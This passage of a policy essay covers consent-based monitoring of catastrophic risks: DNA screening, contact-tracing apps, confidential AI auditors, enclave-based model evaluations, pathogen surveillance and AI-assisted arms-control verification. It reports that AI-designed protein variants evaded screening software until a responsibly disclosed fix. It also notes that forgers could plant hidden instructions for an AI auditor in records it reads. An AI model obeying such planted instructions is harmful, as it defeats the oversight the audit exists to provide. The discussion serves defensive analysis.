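AI has also made screening harder, because it can design new versions of known proteins. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether screening software would recognise such versions of harmful proteins. Their Microsoft-led study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, was published in *Science*. They used AI to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern on a computer, then ran them through four screening programs. The programs' performance varied widely, and some missed a large share of the altered versions.

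The researchers then treated the problem much as security experts treat a software flaw. They privately told governments and the programs' makers, helped develop updates and waited to publish until suppliers had been able to install them. After the updates, the programs caught an average of 97 per cent of the versions that, according to computer models, were most likely to still work. A non-profit organisation controls who can see the most sensitive data.

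Nobody made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful, and the remaining 3 per cent could still matter. But the repair went far better than most repairs to open-source software. Only a few organisations write the screening programs, they employ people to maintain them, and their customers pay for this kind of protection. The update made no difference at suppliers that do not screen.

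### Where screening is compulsory

Some rules on DNA are already compulsory. American law restricts who may receive genetic material that could produce certain dangerous viruses, and many countries require a licence to export particular genes. But these rules cover specific items and do not require suppliers to check every order. At the end of 2025, no general law in the United States, Britain or the European Union required this either. British guidance published in 2024 asked suppliers to screen orders but did not require them to.

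The US government tried to promote screening through its own spending. In 2024 it issued a framework telling federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to replace the framework, but they missed the deadline. The order also called for stronger enforcement, including the loss of current grants and up to five years without new ones. The European Commission went further in December 2025, when it proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require suppliers to screen. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

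Nobody knows how many attacks screening has prevented, because attackers who give up don't report it and, as far as anyone knows, no one has caused a pandemic with DNA bought from a supplier. Contact-tracing apps provide better evidence of what voluntary protection achieves, because researchers could compare areas where many people used an app with areas where few did.

### A voluntary app in a real pandemic

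England and Wales launched the NHS COVID-19 app on 24 September 2020. Phones with the app exchanged random codes over Bluetooth when they were close together. If a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the app alerted the phones that had been near enough for long enough and advised their owners to stay at home. The app did not identify the owners. Officials could fine people who ignored a human contact tracer's instruction to isolate, but they could not enforce the app's advice.

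*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app*, by Chris Wymant, Luca Ferretti and colleagues (Nature, 2021), estimated the app's effects. About 16.5 million people, or 28 per cent of the population, used it regularly. Over its first three months it sent about 1.7 million alerts, and about 6 per cent of the people who received one later developed symptoms and tested positive. The rate was similar among people contacted by human tracers, so the app was not alerting people at random.

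The researchers calculated how many infections the app had prevented in two ways. One was to build up the answer from its parts:

cases averted = alerts × share infected × share of onward infections still preventable × effect of isolation × size of each chain of later cases.

This gave an estimate of 284,000 cases, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000 depending on the assumptions. The weakest part of the estimate is the effect of isolation, because the researchers could not observe what people did after an alert.

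The other method compared neighbouring areas that had similar epidemics before the launch but different levels of app use, and adjusted for differences in poverty and in how rural each area was. Areas with more users had fewer cases, and the size of the difference implied that the app had averted 594,000 cases, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. People who install a health app may also be more careful in other ways, so this figure could be too high. But the link between app use and fewer cases became stronger after an update at the end of October improved the alerts, as one would expect if the app itself was responsible.

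Health authorities recorded about 1.9 million cases in England and Wales during those months. On these estimates, the epidemic would have been 15 to 31 per cent larger without the app. The estimates of deaths averted were 4,200 and 8,700.

The app can send an alert about an encounter only if both people have it. If 28 per cent of people use it and they mix at random, it covers only 0.28 × 0.28, or about 8 per cent, of encounters. Doubling the number of users would quadruple that to about 31 per cent. Each new user therefore makes the app more useful to existing users, and people who don't use it reduce its value by more than their share of the population. But users probably met each other more often than they would by chance, since friends and colleagues tend to make similar choices, and this may be why the app did so well with so few users.

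The app worked at a level of uptake that many people had thought too low. The study found that each extra percentage point of users reduced cases by between 0.8 and 2.3 per cent. News reports had often wrongly described 56 per cent of the population as the minimum for a contact-tracing app to be useful, but that figure came from early modelling, which suggested that an app might stop the epidemic by itself at that level of use. The app didn't stop the epidemic, and England went into compulsory lockdowns in November 2020 and January 2021. Voluntary protection made the wave smaller and saved thousands of lives, but the government still relied on coercion to bring it under control.

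It also became harder to keep people cooperating as the burden on users grew. In one week of July 2021 the app sent nearly 700,000 alerts, and employers complained that they were short of staff. In response, the government changed the app to alert fewer contacts. Even so, Michelle Kendall and colleagues (2023) later estimated that the app averted about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year.

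### What persuades people to join

Making protection free removes one obstacle, but Early Warning and the open-source scanning programmes suggest that price is often not the main one. Organisations also need someone with time to sign up, read the alerts and act on them. Giving them free labour may therefore help more than giving them free information, which is why OpenAI decided to pay for experts.

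Default settings avoid much of this work. In 2018 a Google engineer revealed that fewer than 10 per cent of active Google accounts used two-step login, which requires something besides a password, although it was free and had been available for years. In 2021 Google began switching it on automatically, and soon more than 150 million additional accounts were using it. Break-ins to those accounts fell by half. Google chose people whose accounts already had the necessary backup details, so the change might have gone less smoothly for everybody else. The effect is still much larger than any awareness campaign is likely to produce.

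Defaults work less well where an update could stop a machine that people depend on. A hospital may have good reason to test a patch before installing it on a scanner, and a factory may have to stop production to install one. DNA screening is something like a default when a supplier screens every order, because the customer doesn't have to do anything, but someone first has to persuade the supplier to screen.

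Insurers have a reason to reward precautions because they pay for the damage. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations with five basic kinds of protection, including prompt updates. Small organisations that certify their whole business can get free cyber insurance. The government says that certified organisations make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims, but careful organisations are more likely to apply, so certification explains only part of the difference. In a 2025 government survey, only about 3 per cent of businesses said they had the certificate. Insurance also does little to prevent a global catastrophe, because an insurer can refuse to cover losses that would bankrupt it, and then it has no reason to reward anyone for preventing them.

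Large buyers can require suppliers to adopt protections as a condition of doing business. The British government has required Cyber Essentials for some of its contracts since 2014, and the American framework for DNA screening used research grants in the same way. Such conditions can reach suppliers that would ignore advice, but only if they depend on the buyer's money. A DNA supplier with no federally funded customers has no such incentive to screen.

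Singapore's contact-tracing programme shows how much participation can rise when people need to join to enter everyday places. Fewer than half of residents had joined by October 2020, when the government announced that people would soon need the app or a free token to enter many public places. By early January nearly 80 per cent had joined. That month a minister told parliament that the police could use the data in criminal investigations, although the government had earlier said that it was only for contact tracing. Parliament then limited this use to serious crimes, but people had already joined relying on the earlier assurance.

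| Method | Example | Result | What happens to those who decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free supply | Early Warning | About 13,000 members by 2025 | They stay as they were |
| Default | Google's two-step login | Over 150 million accounts, with half as many break-ins | They have to switch it off |
| Insurance | Cyber Essentials | 92 per cent fewer claims, partly because careful firms apply | They miss the free cover |
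| Condition of entry | Singapore's app and token | From under half of residents to nearly 80 per cent | They cannot enter many public places |

### When pressure stops being voluntary

Free supply is an inducement. A default is voluntary as long as people know about it and can easily change it. If a company hid the setting, or made the rest of the product work badly for anyone who changed it, people's acceptance would be very weak evidence of their consent. A default that is voluntary for customers can still depend on coercing manufacturers. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require manufacturers of connected products to provide security updates, installed automatically by default where possible, though customers can opt out.

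Insurance is harder to classify. A discount for careful firms is an inducement. If an insurer raises the price for careless firms, they are worse off than last year, but the insurer may only be charging for a risk it had underestimated, much like Frankfurt's merchant. But if the law requires every firm to have insurance and every insurer demands the same precautions, a firm that refuses has to close, and the insurers are in effect enforcing a rule for the government.

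Whether a purchasing condition is coercive depends on what the recipient already had and where else it could get money. A government makes an offer when it promises a laboratory a new grant on condition that it buys screened DNA. If the government says it will otherwise cancel an existing grant and withhold new ones for five years, that is a threat, even if no law bans unscreened DNA. The laboratory would be left much worse off than before, and a university department with no other source of money may have no reasonable choice but to comply. The threat may still be justified, since the public has a strong interest in not funding work that could cause a pandemic.

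Singapore's rule was coercive too. People who declined lost access to places they had been free to enter, and they could not switch governments as a customer can switch businesses. In England, the law compelled businesses but left use of the app voluntary. Pubs and restaurants had to display a code that visitors could scan with the app, but visitors could leave their contact details instead. Seventy-two per cent of the population did not use the app regularly.

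## Monitoring that the monitored accept

Users of the NHS app gave up very little privacy, because it could warn them without identifying them. Most monitoring for catastrophic risks would need more sensitive data, such as a DNA supplier's customer list or an AI company's unreleased models, which the owners have good reasons to keep private. Consent-based monitoring therefore works best when someone can check the data without getting a copy of it.

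### Revealing one fact and hiding the rest

A dog that sniffs luggage for explosives can show that a suitcase is safe without anyone opening it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the dog as an early example of structured transparency, a name Eric Drexler suggested. Structured transparency means enforcing agreed rules about who can learn what, when they can learn it, and what they can do with it.

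This is difficult with ordinary documents because anyone who receives a copy can usually do what they like with it. Documents also contain several facts at once, so a woman who shows her driving licence to prove her age reveals her address too. An outside inspector could read everything and report only the relevant fact, but someone would then have to monitor the inspector.

The paper divides the task into five parts. Suppose a DNA supplier wants to prove to a health ministry that it checks its orders:

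| Part | What it provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process data that they cannot see | Software searches the order book, but no official reads it |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the data | The ministry learns how many orders went unchecked, but not who placed them |
| Input verification | The data comes from a trusted source | The supplier's DNA-making machines sign each record, so nobody can invent an order book for the audit |
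| Output verification | The processing was correct | The ministry can confirm that the agreed software produced the result |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | A new search needs approval from both the supplier and the ministry |

Output privacy is hard to achieve because answers about groups can reveal individual records. If the ministry could ask yes-or-no questions about groups of customers, it could find the one buyer of a particular gene among 1,000 customers in ten questions, by halving the list each time. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the answers, so that no single record changes them much. This suits a study of average behaviour, but a ministry worried about a pandemic may be looking for a single dangerous order, which the noise would hide. The two sides would have to agree in advance which findings are serious enough to reveal in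 full.

### An AI auditor that both sides hire

An AI could check far more than a fixed search can. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a confidential AI auditor that would work roughly as follows. The supplier and the ministry hire it together and agree on its questions, such as whether the supplier has shipped any dangerous gene without checking the customer. The AI reads all the supplier's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then writes a report that answers the questions and assesses how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Both sides receive the report, and the auditor's servers delete the supplier's data.

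The access rating matters because a finding of no violations means little if the supplier withheld half its records. A human auditor can give a similar rating, but she remembers what she has read and might later work for a competitor.

Agreeing on the questions could take months. Forethought suggests automated negotiation, in which each side has an AI delegate that asks about that side's priorities and bargains for it. A neutral AI mediator hears private information from both delegates, looks for terms that both sides would accept, and returns a proposal for people to approve. The parties would still sometimes gain by lying to the mediator, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies. An auditor could reduce this problem by checking some of their claims. For example, if a supplier said it could afford only five inspections a year, the auditor could look at its accounts.

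Forethought thinks the security needed for high-stakes negotiation is not available yet, and that auditors would have to be very reliable to be really useful. It suggests starting with financial and legal audits, where mistakes do less harm.

### What the demonstrations computed

Engineers have tested part of this with secure enclaves. An enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Before sending any data, each party can compare this fingerprint with that of the software it approved.

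In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes their trial. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests. A researcher wrote the test using fake versions of both, and the two organisations reviewed and approved the code. The enclave then ran the model on the five rows, sent the results to the researcher and shut down. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, and people spent all but 71 seconds of that preparing and approving the test.

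The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it, but not that either would trust the system with a real secret, since OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that both assets were public. The researcher could also see the model's whole design, which a company would normally hide, and nobody was trying to cheat.

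Tests with real secrets followed two years later. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the non-profit evaluator AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from 2025. AVERI used unpublished prompts on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Google could not see the prompts, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

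That was progress, but AVERI had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. It could not inspect all of Google's code, because removing the secret parts would have taken too much engineering. Google's cloud hosted the enclave, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what was running there. A rival government would probably not accept such terms. The paper also gives no scores, so it provides evidence about confidentiality but not about the model's safety.

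### Volunteers at the airport

Public health has much longer experience of monitoring by consent. Since 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, has asked arriving air travellers for nasal swabs. Under the procedure described in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, volunteers sign a consent form, answer a short anonymous questionnaire and take two swabs. A laboratory pools one swab from each of five to ten people and tests the mixture. If it finds a virus, it tests each person's second swab separately and may read the virus's genetic code. It does no human genetic testing.

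The programme passed one million volunteers in January 2026, and had also analysed more than 2,600 samples of aircraft wastewater, according to the CDC (2026). A one-year contract for the work cost about $16 million in 2023, AirportXNews reported. Roughly 350,000 people were volunteering each year at that time, so the cost was about $45 per volunteer.

Friedman, Morfino and Ernst (2025), in *Leveraging a Strategic Public–Private Partnership to Launch an Airport-Based Pathogen Monitoring Program*, report that the programme found two Omicron subvariants of the Covid virus six weeks before anyone else reported them, and a later group of mutations three weeks ahead. Two of the three authors work for the programme's contractors. The paper counts detections but does not estimate how many infections the early warnings prevented.

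The variant BA.3.2 is a more recent case. *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2* (Shakya, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces its first American detection to a volunteer who arrived from the Netherlands on 27 June 2025. The first report of an American patient with the variant came more than six months later, on 5 January 2026. But American laboratories now sequence far fewer samples from patients than they did in 2023, so part of that lead reflects weak monitoring of patients.

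The programme also found BA.3.2 in travellers from Japan and Kenya, although neither country had reported it. It needed only the travellers' consent, not that of either government. Monitoring at a border can therefore provide information about a country whose government is unable or unwilling to collect it.

Very few travellers need to take part. The formula for the chance of at least one laboratory leak also gives the chance of finding at least one infected traveller. The programme had about 7,250 volunteers in a typical week of 2024. If one arrival in 10,000 carries a new virus and the test always detects it, the chance of finding it is about 52 per cent in one week and 94 per cent in four. If infected people are only half as likely to volunteer, the chances fall to 30 and 77 per cent. Uneven participation delays the warning but probably doesn't prevent it, as long as nobody is deliberately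 avoiding detection.

### Wastewater

Sewage contains genetic material from nearly everyone in a town, including people who never see a doctor. In most states, BA.3.2 appeared in wastewater many weeks before laboratories found it in patients.

Adalja, Cicero and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance*, report that the CDC spent about $360 million a year on genetic monitoring from 2020 to 2025, mostly on wastewater. The programmes had about 1,500 sampling sites and covered 45 per cent of the population. They cost a little over $2 a year for each person covered, compared with the $140 that Bostrom's freedom tag would cost.

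Most of the programmes test only for expected viruses and cannot detect an unfamiliar one. Finding an engineered pathogen would probably require sequencing everything in the sample, which costs more and usually takes at least several days. A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it, and in at least some cases the airport programme does not routinely share its results with the nearest city.

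Even at this price, funding fell to $155 million in 2026, and the president asked for $70 million for 2027. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that the CDC had no money to run the national wastewater programme after 30 September 2026. Ladyzhets (2026), in *National COVID-19 trends, September 29*, reported that a gap between contracts was about to restrict the data further. Early warning is a public good, so it can go unfunded even when everyone accepts being monitored.

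### When a country has to report on itself

Testing swabs and sewage is useful partly because governments don't always report outbreaks promptly. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government has 48 hours to assess reports of an urgent event. If the event could become an international emergency, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within another 24 hours. The WHO can also ask the government about news reports. If the government refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries, but it cannot send in inspectors uninvited or impose a fine. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 created a committee to help countries comply but added no penalties.

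The WHO learned of the Covid outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website. HealthMap, an automated system that scans the internet for signs of disease, had sent out an alert the night before. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January. By then Chinese state laboratories had sequenced the virus, but the authorities had told them not to publish. The sequence became public on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without permission. The authorities closed that team's laboratory the next day for "rectification". On 20 January, China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people.

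These delays led to many more infections. Shengjie Lai and colleagues later estimated that China would have had 66 per cent fewer cases by the end of February if it had taken its control measures one week earlier, and 95 per cent fewer if it had taken them three weeks earlier.

Local officials had reasons to keep bad news from Beijing, and early evidence was confusing, so the problem was not simply that a government knew the truth and hid it. A system that relies on the affected state also relies on each official who must pass the news upwards.

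Prompt reporting can also hurt the country that reports. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, within days of identifying it, and dozens of countries quickly restricted travel from southern Africa. The next government to find a dangerous variant might reasonably hesitate to report it. Incentives such as guaranteed vaccines or compensation could make governments more willing to report early. AI that analyzes news, genetic sequences and travel data could also make hiding an outbreak less worthwhile, because other countries would find out anyway.

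### Who refuses, and what refusal reveals

The people who accept monitoring are often those who least need it. In 2021, before the national programme began, California offered free Covid tests to travellers arriving in San Francisco. Foote, Bouchard and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pilot Surveillance Program to Identify Emerging SARS-CoV-2 Variants in International Travelers* that 2.1 per cent of arrivals enrolled and only about a quarter of those sent in a result, or about one traveller in 180. The volunteers were generally more likely to be vaccinated than people in the countries they had left. Only 0.7 per cent tested positive, far below the rate in California, although travellers also had to test negative before they flew.

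Testing careful travellers who volunteer is still useful, because they can catch a new virus like anyone else. Voluntary monitoring is less reliable for detecting deliberate wrongdoing, because a bioterrorist can walk past the CDC's table and a company that is secretly breaking a safety rule can decline an audit.

Such a company may reveal itself by refusing. Economists have argued since the early 1980s that when firms can easily prove their quality, silence looks suspicious. The best firms disclose first, then the next best disclose to avoid being mistaken for the rest, and eventually only the worst stay silent. In practice, many decent firms also stay silent because disclosure takes effort or would expose trade secrets.

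Suppose five laboratories in 100 are breaking a rule, and all five refuse an audit. If 45 of the 95 honest laboratories also refuse, only 10 per cent of the refusers are guilty, so refusal is weak evidence of guilt. If ten honest laboratories refuse, 33 per cent of the refusers are guilty, and if only one does, 83 per cent are. Confidential auditing could reduce the number of honest refusers by removing their main reason to refuse. Refusal still would not prove that a particular laboratory was guilty, and a lone honest refuser would come under strong suspicion.

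### When the auditor is wrong

A laboratory could also accept the audit and cheat. An enclave can prove which software ran, but not that the supplier handed over its real order book. Forethought says that checking an institution is substantially harder when it manipulates its own data. It recommends building prototypes that try to tell real company records from counterfeit ones. Forgers would have AI too, and could use it to produce years of consistent emails and invoices. They could also hide instructions to the auditor in the documents it reads.

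Records that someone else holds are harder to fake. To falsify its order book, a DNA supplier would have to make it match its bank payments, its courier's deliveries and its purchases of chemicals. But each extra source requires another party's consent and makes the audit more intrusive.

The auditor may also make honest mistakes. An innocent supplier should be able to challenge the auditor's report, but this is difficult if the data no longer exists. The supplier could keep the data while both sides keep a cryptographic fingerprint of it. A second auditor could then check the same records and confirm that nobody had altered them.

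### When it costs too much to say no

A traveller who declines a swab at an American airport loses nothing. For part of the pandemic, the US government also required a negative Covid test before departure, and anyone who refused to be tested could not fly. The tests were similar, but only the airport swab was voluntary in any strong sense.

Work and trade often resemble the second case. Suppose a virus laboratory asks its technicians to let an AI read their messages for signs of misuse. A technician who fears losing her job will probably agree, whatever she thinks of it. For this reason, European data-protection regulators generally doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring by their employer. A supplier that must accept an audit to keep selling in Europe is in much the same position. As with a trade ban, the pressure may be justified, but agreement given under it is not evidence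 that consent is enough.

Sometimes the people being monitored are not asked. A supplier can agree to an audit that covers its customers' research, and a city can agree to test the sewage of everyone who lives there. *Aircraft Wastewater Surveillance for Early Detection of SARS-CoV-2 Variants* (Morfino, Bart and colleagues, 2023) lists as an advantage that testing an aircraft's wastewater needs no active involvement from passengers. Passengers also have no practical way to refuse. Most people would probably accept this if the results described only the whole plane or town, but an institution is still consenting on their behalf.

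### Keeping the data to its purpose

People may accept monitoring for one purpose and later find it used for another, as happened in Singapore. Full sequencing of wastewater is the method best suited to finding an unknown pathogen, but it is also the most open to misuse. Adalja and colleagues warn that it can pick up human DNA and could reveal how common HIV or drug use is in a neighbourhood.

A monitoring programme can expand its uses without breaching trust. The CDC's airport programme began with Covid and now also tests for influenza and other viruses. The CDC announced the change, invited public comment and asks each new traveller for consent. Singapore's users had no such choice about the data they had already handed over.

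Data is safest when nobody keeps it. Laboratories can discard human genetic sequences before storing the rest, and an auditor can delete what it has read. If some data must be kept, a secure enclave can block any search that the agreed parties have not approved. A time limit on the programme also helps, because officials then have to justify continuing it instead of critics having to justify ending it.

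Such safeguards could make monitoring more acceptable without making it harder to abuse later. Once every DNA supplier has the auditing software, a government can make audits compulsory by passing one law. It doesn't have to pay to build the system, and it can point out that the audits are private and cheap. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues call their tools morally agnostic because a system can protect data perfectly while serving a harmful purpose. Forethought adds that confidential coordination could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup.

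But the same tools weaken the case for more intrusive powers. A government that can learn whether a supplier checks its orders has less reason to demand the whole order book.

Much depends on who can change the rules and where they live. If a new search needs approval from three keyholders in one country, that country's courts can order them to cooperate. No single government can compel all three when they live in rival countries.

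## Using AI to check nuclear and biological agreements

Rival governments have checked each other's weapons for decades without anyone above them to enforce the rules. A check usually starts with a declaration. For example, a state that has promised not to build nuclear weapons might tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, that a plant holds 1,000 drums of enriched uranium. Cameras and seals then record what happens to the drums between inspections. If a camera shows a crane moving a drum on a night when the plant reported no work, the agency treats this as an anomaly and asks for an explanation. If the answer is unconvincing, it asks for access to the building. Inspectors measure what is there, and the agency reaches a finding.

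*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how inspectors find nuclear sites that a state has not declared. National intelligence agencies pass them tips, and the inspectors add their own information, pick out a suspect site and investigate it. These investigations are much more common in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that makes such visits politically easier. AI can speed up nearly every step, but inspectors still need the state's permission to enter.

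### How much, how soon and how surely

The IAEA plans its inspections around three goals. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material someone might be able to make into a bomb. The timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should notice that this much is missing, and the detection probability is their chance of noticing at all.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal | Time to turn it into bomb parts |
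|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month | Days to weeks |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month | Days to weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months | One to three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year | Three months to a year |

The IAEA calls the first three materials "direct use" because a bomb maker would not need to enrich them further or transform them in a reactor. The last column shows what the agency calls conversion time. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the definition, which excludes the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device. Even so, a state that already had plutonium metal could shape it into bomb parts in about ten days, so inspectors could meet their one-month goal and still be too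 late.

Inspectors rarely measure everything. If someone has emptied 10 of the 1,000 drums and inspectors open n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one empty drum is about

1 − (1 − n/1,000)^10.

Inspectors have to open 206 drums to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation. If AI took over enough of their paperwork for them to open 412, the chance would rise to 99.5 per cent.

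Powders and liquids are harder to check than drums. If a large plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Some plutonium also sticks in pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure. AI might estimate that residue better, but the estimate would have to be very accurate to reveal that 8 kg was missing.

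### Reviewing footage and records

AI already saves nuclear inspectors a lot of time reviewing surveillance video. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool European Commission scientists built for inspectors in the EU. The inspectors train it to recognise periods when something relevant may have happened. In one case, it cut the number of events they had to review by hand from 700 in six months to 11.

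The centre says the tool still finds everything that matters, but it doesn't give a miss rate. Inspectors could measure one by staging removals and counting how many the tool catches. Even if it caught all 50 in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 6 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 catches in a row.

Nuclear sites also keep their footage secret, so developers have little to train models on. Rocha, Ruuska and colleagues, who built the European tool with IAEA staff, mention the lack of ready-trained models for this work. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) tested general models that handle both images and text, which may need far fewer training examples.

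AI can also combine records that look innocent on their own. A country might import unusually strong steel and vacuum pumps, build a hall with a large power supply, and stop publishing work by certain physicists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. An AI that reads customs data and journals in every language could notice such a gap much sooner, though scientists also stop publishing when they retire or lose their funding.

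The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a report on a January 2025 workshop, says that AI already helps sort open-source information and review footage, and that it cannot replace inspectors or recommend conclusions. Models have improved a lot since then, so some of the workshop's technical doubts may be out of date. But a government accused of building a bomb will want reasons it can examine and a person accountable for them, however good the model is.

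### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a network of about 300 stations, which monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The stations pick up tens of thousands of earthquakes and other events a year. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake one block of rock slides past another, so the two produce different mixtures of seismic waves.

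Software first has to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. In 2013 Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth described NET-VISA, a program that looks for the set of events that best explains the signals at all stations together. It missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the software the test-ban organisation was using, and found some that human analysts had overlooked.

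Seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. Radioactive xenon in the air can, but it may take days or weeks to reach a monitoring station, and a well-sealed test may leak very little. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty therefore lets members request an on-site inspection, which requires the approval of 30 of the 51 states on its executive council. But the treaty can't enter into force until nine more states, including the United States, China and Russia, ratify it. For now, its organisation can detect a suspicious explosion but can't send inspectors. A dispute over the number of inspections also helped keep underground tests out of the first test ban in 1963.

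### Counting missiles from orbit

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier and opposed further inspections on its territory. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) propose keeping the limits and checking them by satellite, with each side helping the other to see, which they call "cooperative technical means".

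For example, the United States could choose a Russian missile silo and a time, and Russia would open the silo's door as a satellite passed. Bombers would have codes painted on them. Radar satellites, which work through cloud and darkness, would monitor the air bases, and AI would detect, classify and count the bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper camera to read the codes.

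Russia could also uncover the front of a chosen missile so that a satellite could count its warheads. Either side could lay metal chains across roads near weapons stores. A truck driving over the chains would shift them, and satellite radar could detect the change on its next pass. AI would compare the radar images from each pass and alert an analyst to any change.

Whether satellites detect a missile being loaded into its silo depends largely on how often they pass. Loading a large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, according to an American estimate from 2000. If a satellite passes every four hours and gets a usable image 70 per cent of the time, the chance of getting no usable image in three passes is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent. A state that knows the satellites' orbits could try to work between passes, so the gaps must be shorter than the time needed to load a missile.

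Some evidence suggests that remote monitoring can be enough to verify an arms agreement. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. But satellites cannot tell a real warhead from a dummy, and Morić and Korda accept that small-scale cheating could escape notice. They think this is tolerable because cheating would have to be large to matter. For example, twenty hidden warheads would add little to an arsenal of 1,550.

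The scheme relies entirely on consent, since either side could refuse to open a silo. Morić and Korda think a refusal to cooperate reveals more than inspections do, because inspections rarely uncover a violation directly. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) discusses "demonstrative verification", in which a state could show that it is keeping to a limit without first signing a treaty.

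### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an AI scans 10,000 sites around the world, five of which are breaking an agreement. It flags 95 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

0.95 × 5 = 4.75 true alarms
0.01 × 9,995 = about 100 false alarms.

Although the AI correctly classifies 99 per cent of all sites, fewer than 5 per cent of the sites it flags violate the agreement. Most flags are false alarms because so few of the monitored sites are in violation. Bostrom's freedom tags have the same problem, since few of the people they monitor are guilty.

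A second, equally accurate system could check the 105 flagged sites using different evidence, such as trade records instead of satellite images. If its mistakes are independent of the first system's, it would flag about 4.5 of the violators and only one of the innocent sites, so about 82 per cent of the sites flagged by both systems would be violators. However, violators would have two chances to escape detection, and the expected number missed would rise from 0.25 to about 0.5.

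The improvement depends on the two systems making independent errors. A new vaccine factory might trigger false alarms in both, because it looks like a weapons plant from above and buys the same equipment. If half of the false alarms have a shared cause like this, about 50 innocent sites fail both checks, and only 8 per cent of the sites that fail both are guilty. The 95 per cent detection rate may also be an overestimate, since a violator who knows what the AI flags will try to avoid it.

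People have to follow up the alarms, and the IAEA has about 275 inspectors, according to an agency bulletin. If a team of four spent two weeks on each of the 105 alarms, following up one scan would take about 7 per cent of the inspectors' combined working time for the year. Monthly scans that each produced as many new alarms would take about four-fifths of it.

A visit can settle many of these cases. Inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory can find specks of uranium on the cloth and tell whether they have been enriched. Visits can also clear innocent sites. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, showed the UN Security Council satellite photographs of what he said were decontamination vehicles at Iraqi chemical weapons sites. A UN inspector said that whenever American tips had led his colleagues to such vehicles, they had turned out to be water trucks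 or fire engines. An AI trained on photographs labelled the same way would have repeated the mistake.

### The American proposal for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has never had inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a system for checking compliance, and the United States rejected it in 2001. President Trump nonetheless told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

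He spent less than two minutes on the subject, and the White House published no plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a specialist with 29 years' experience of the convention's meetings, describes what happened next. At a lunchtime event in Geneva in December 2025, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and improve screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification again only at the end, without connecting it to AI. The US delegation submitted no working paper, and the speakers avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system.

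According to Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?*, the Russian president's spokesman called the idea "brilliant in itself" and wanted states to write it into international agreements. But Russia later blocked the agenda at the December meeting.

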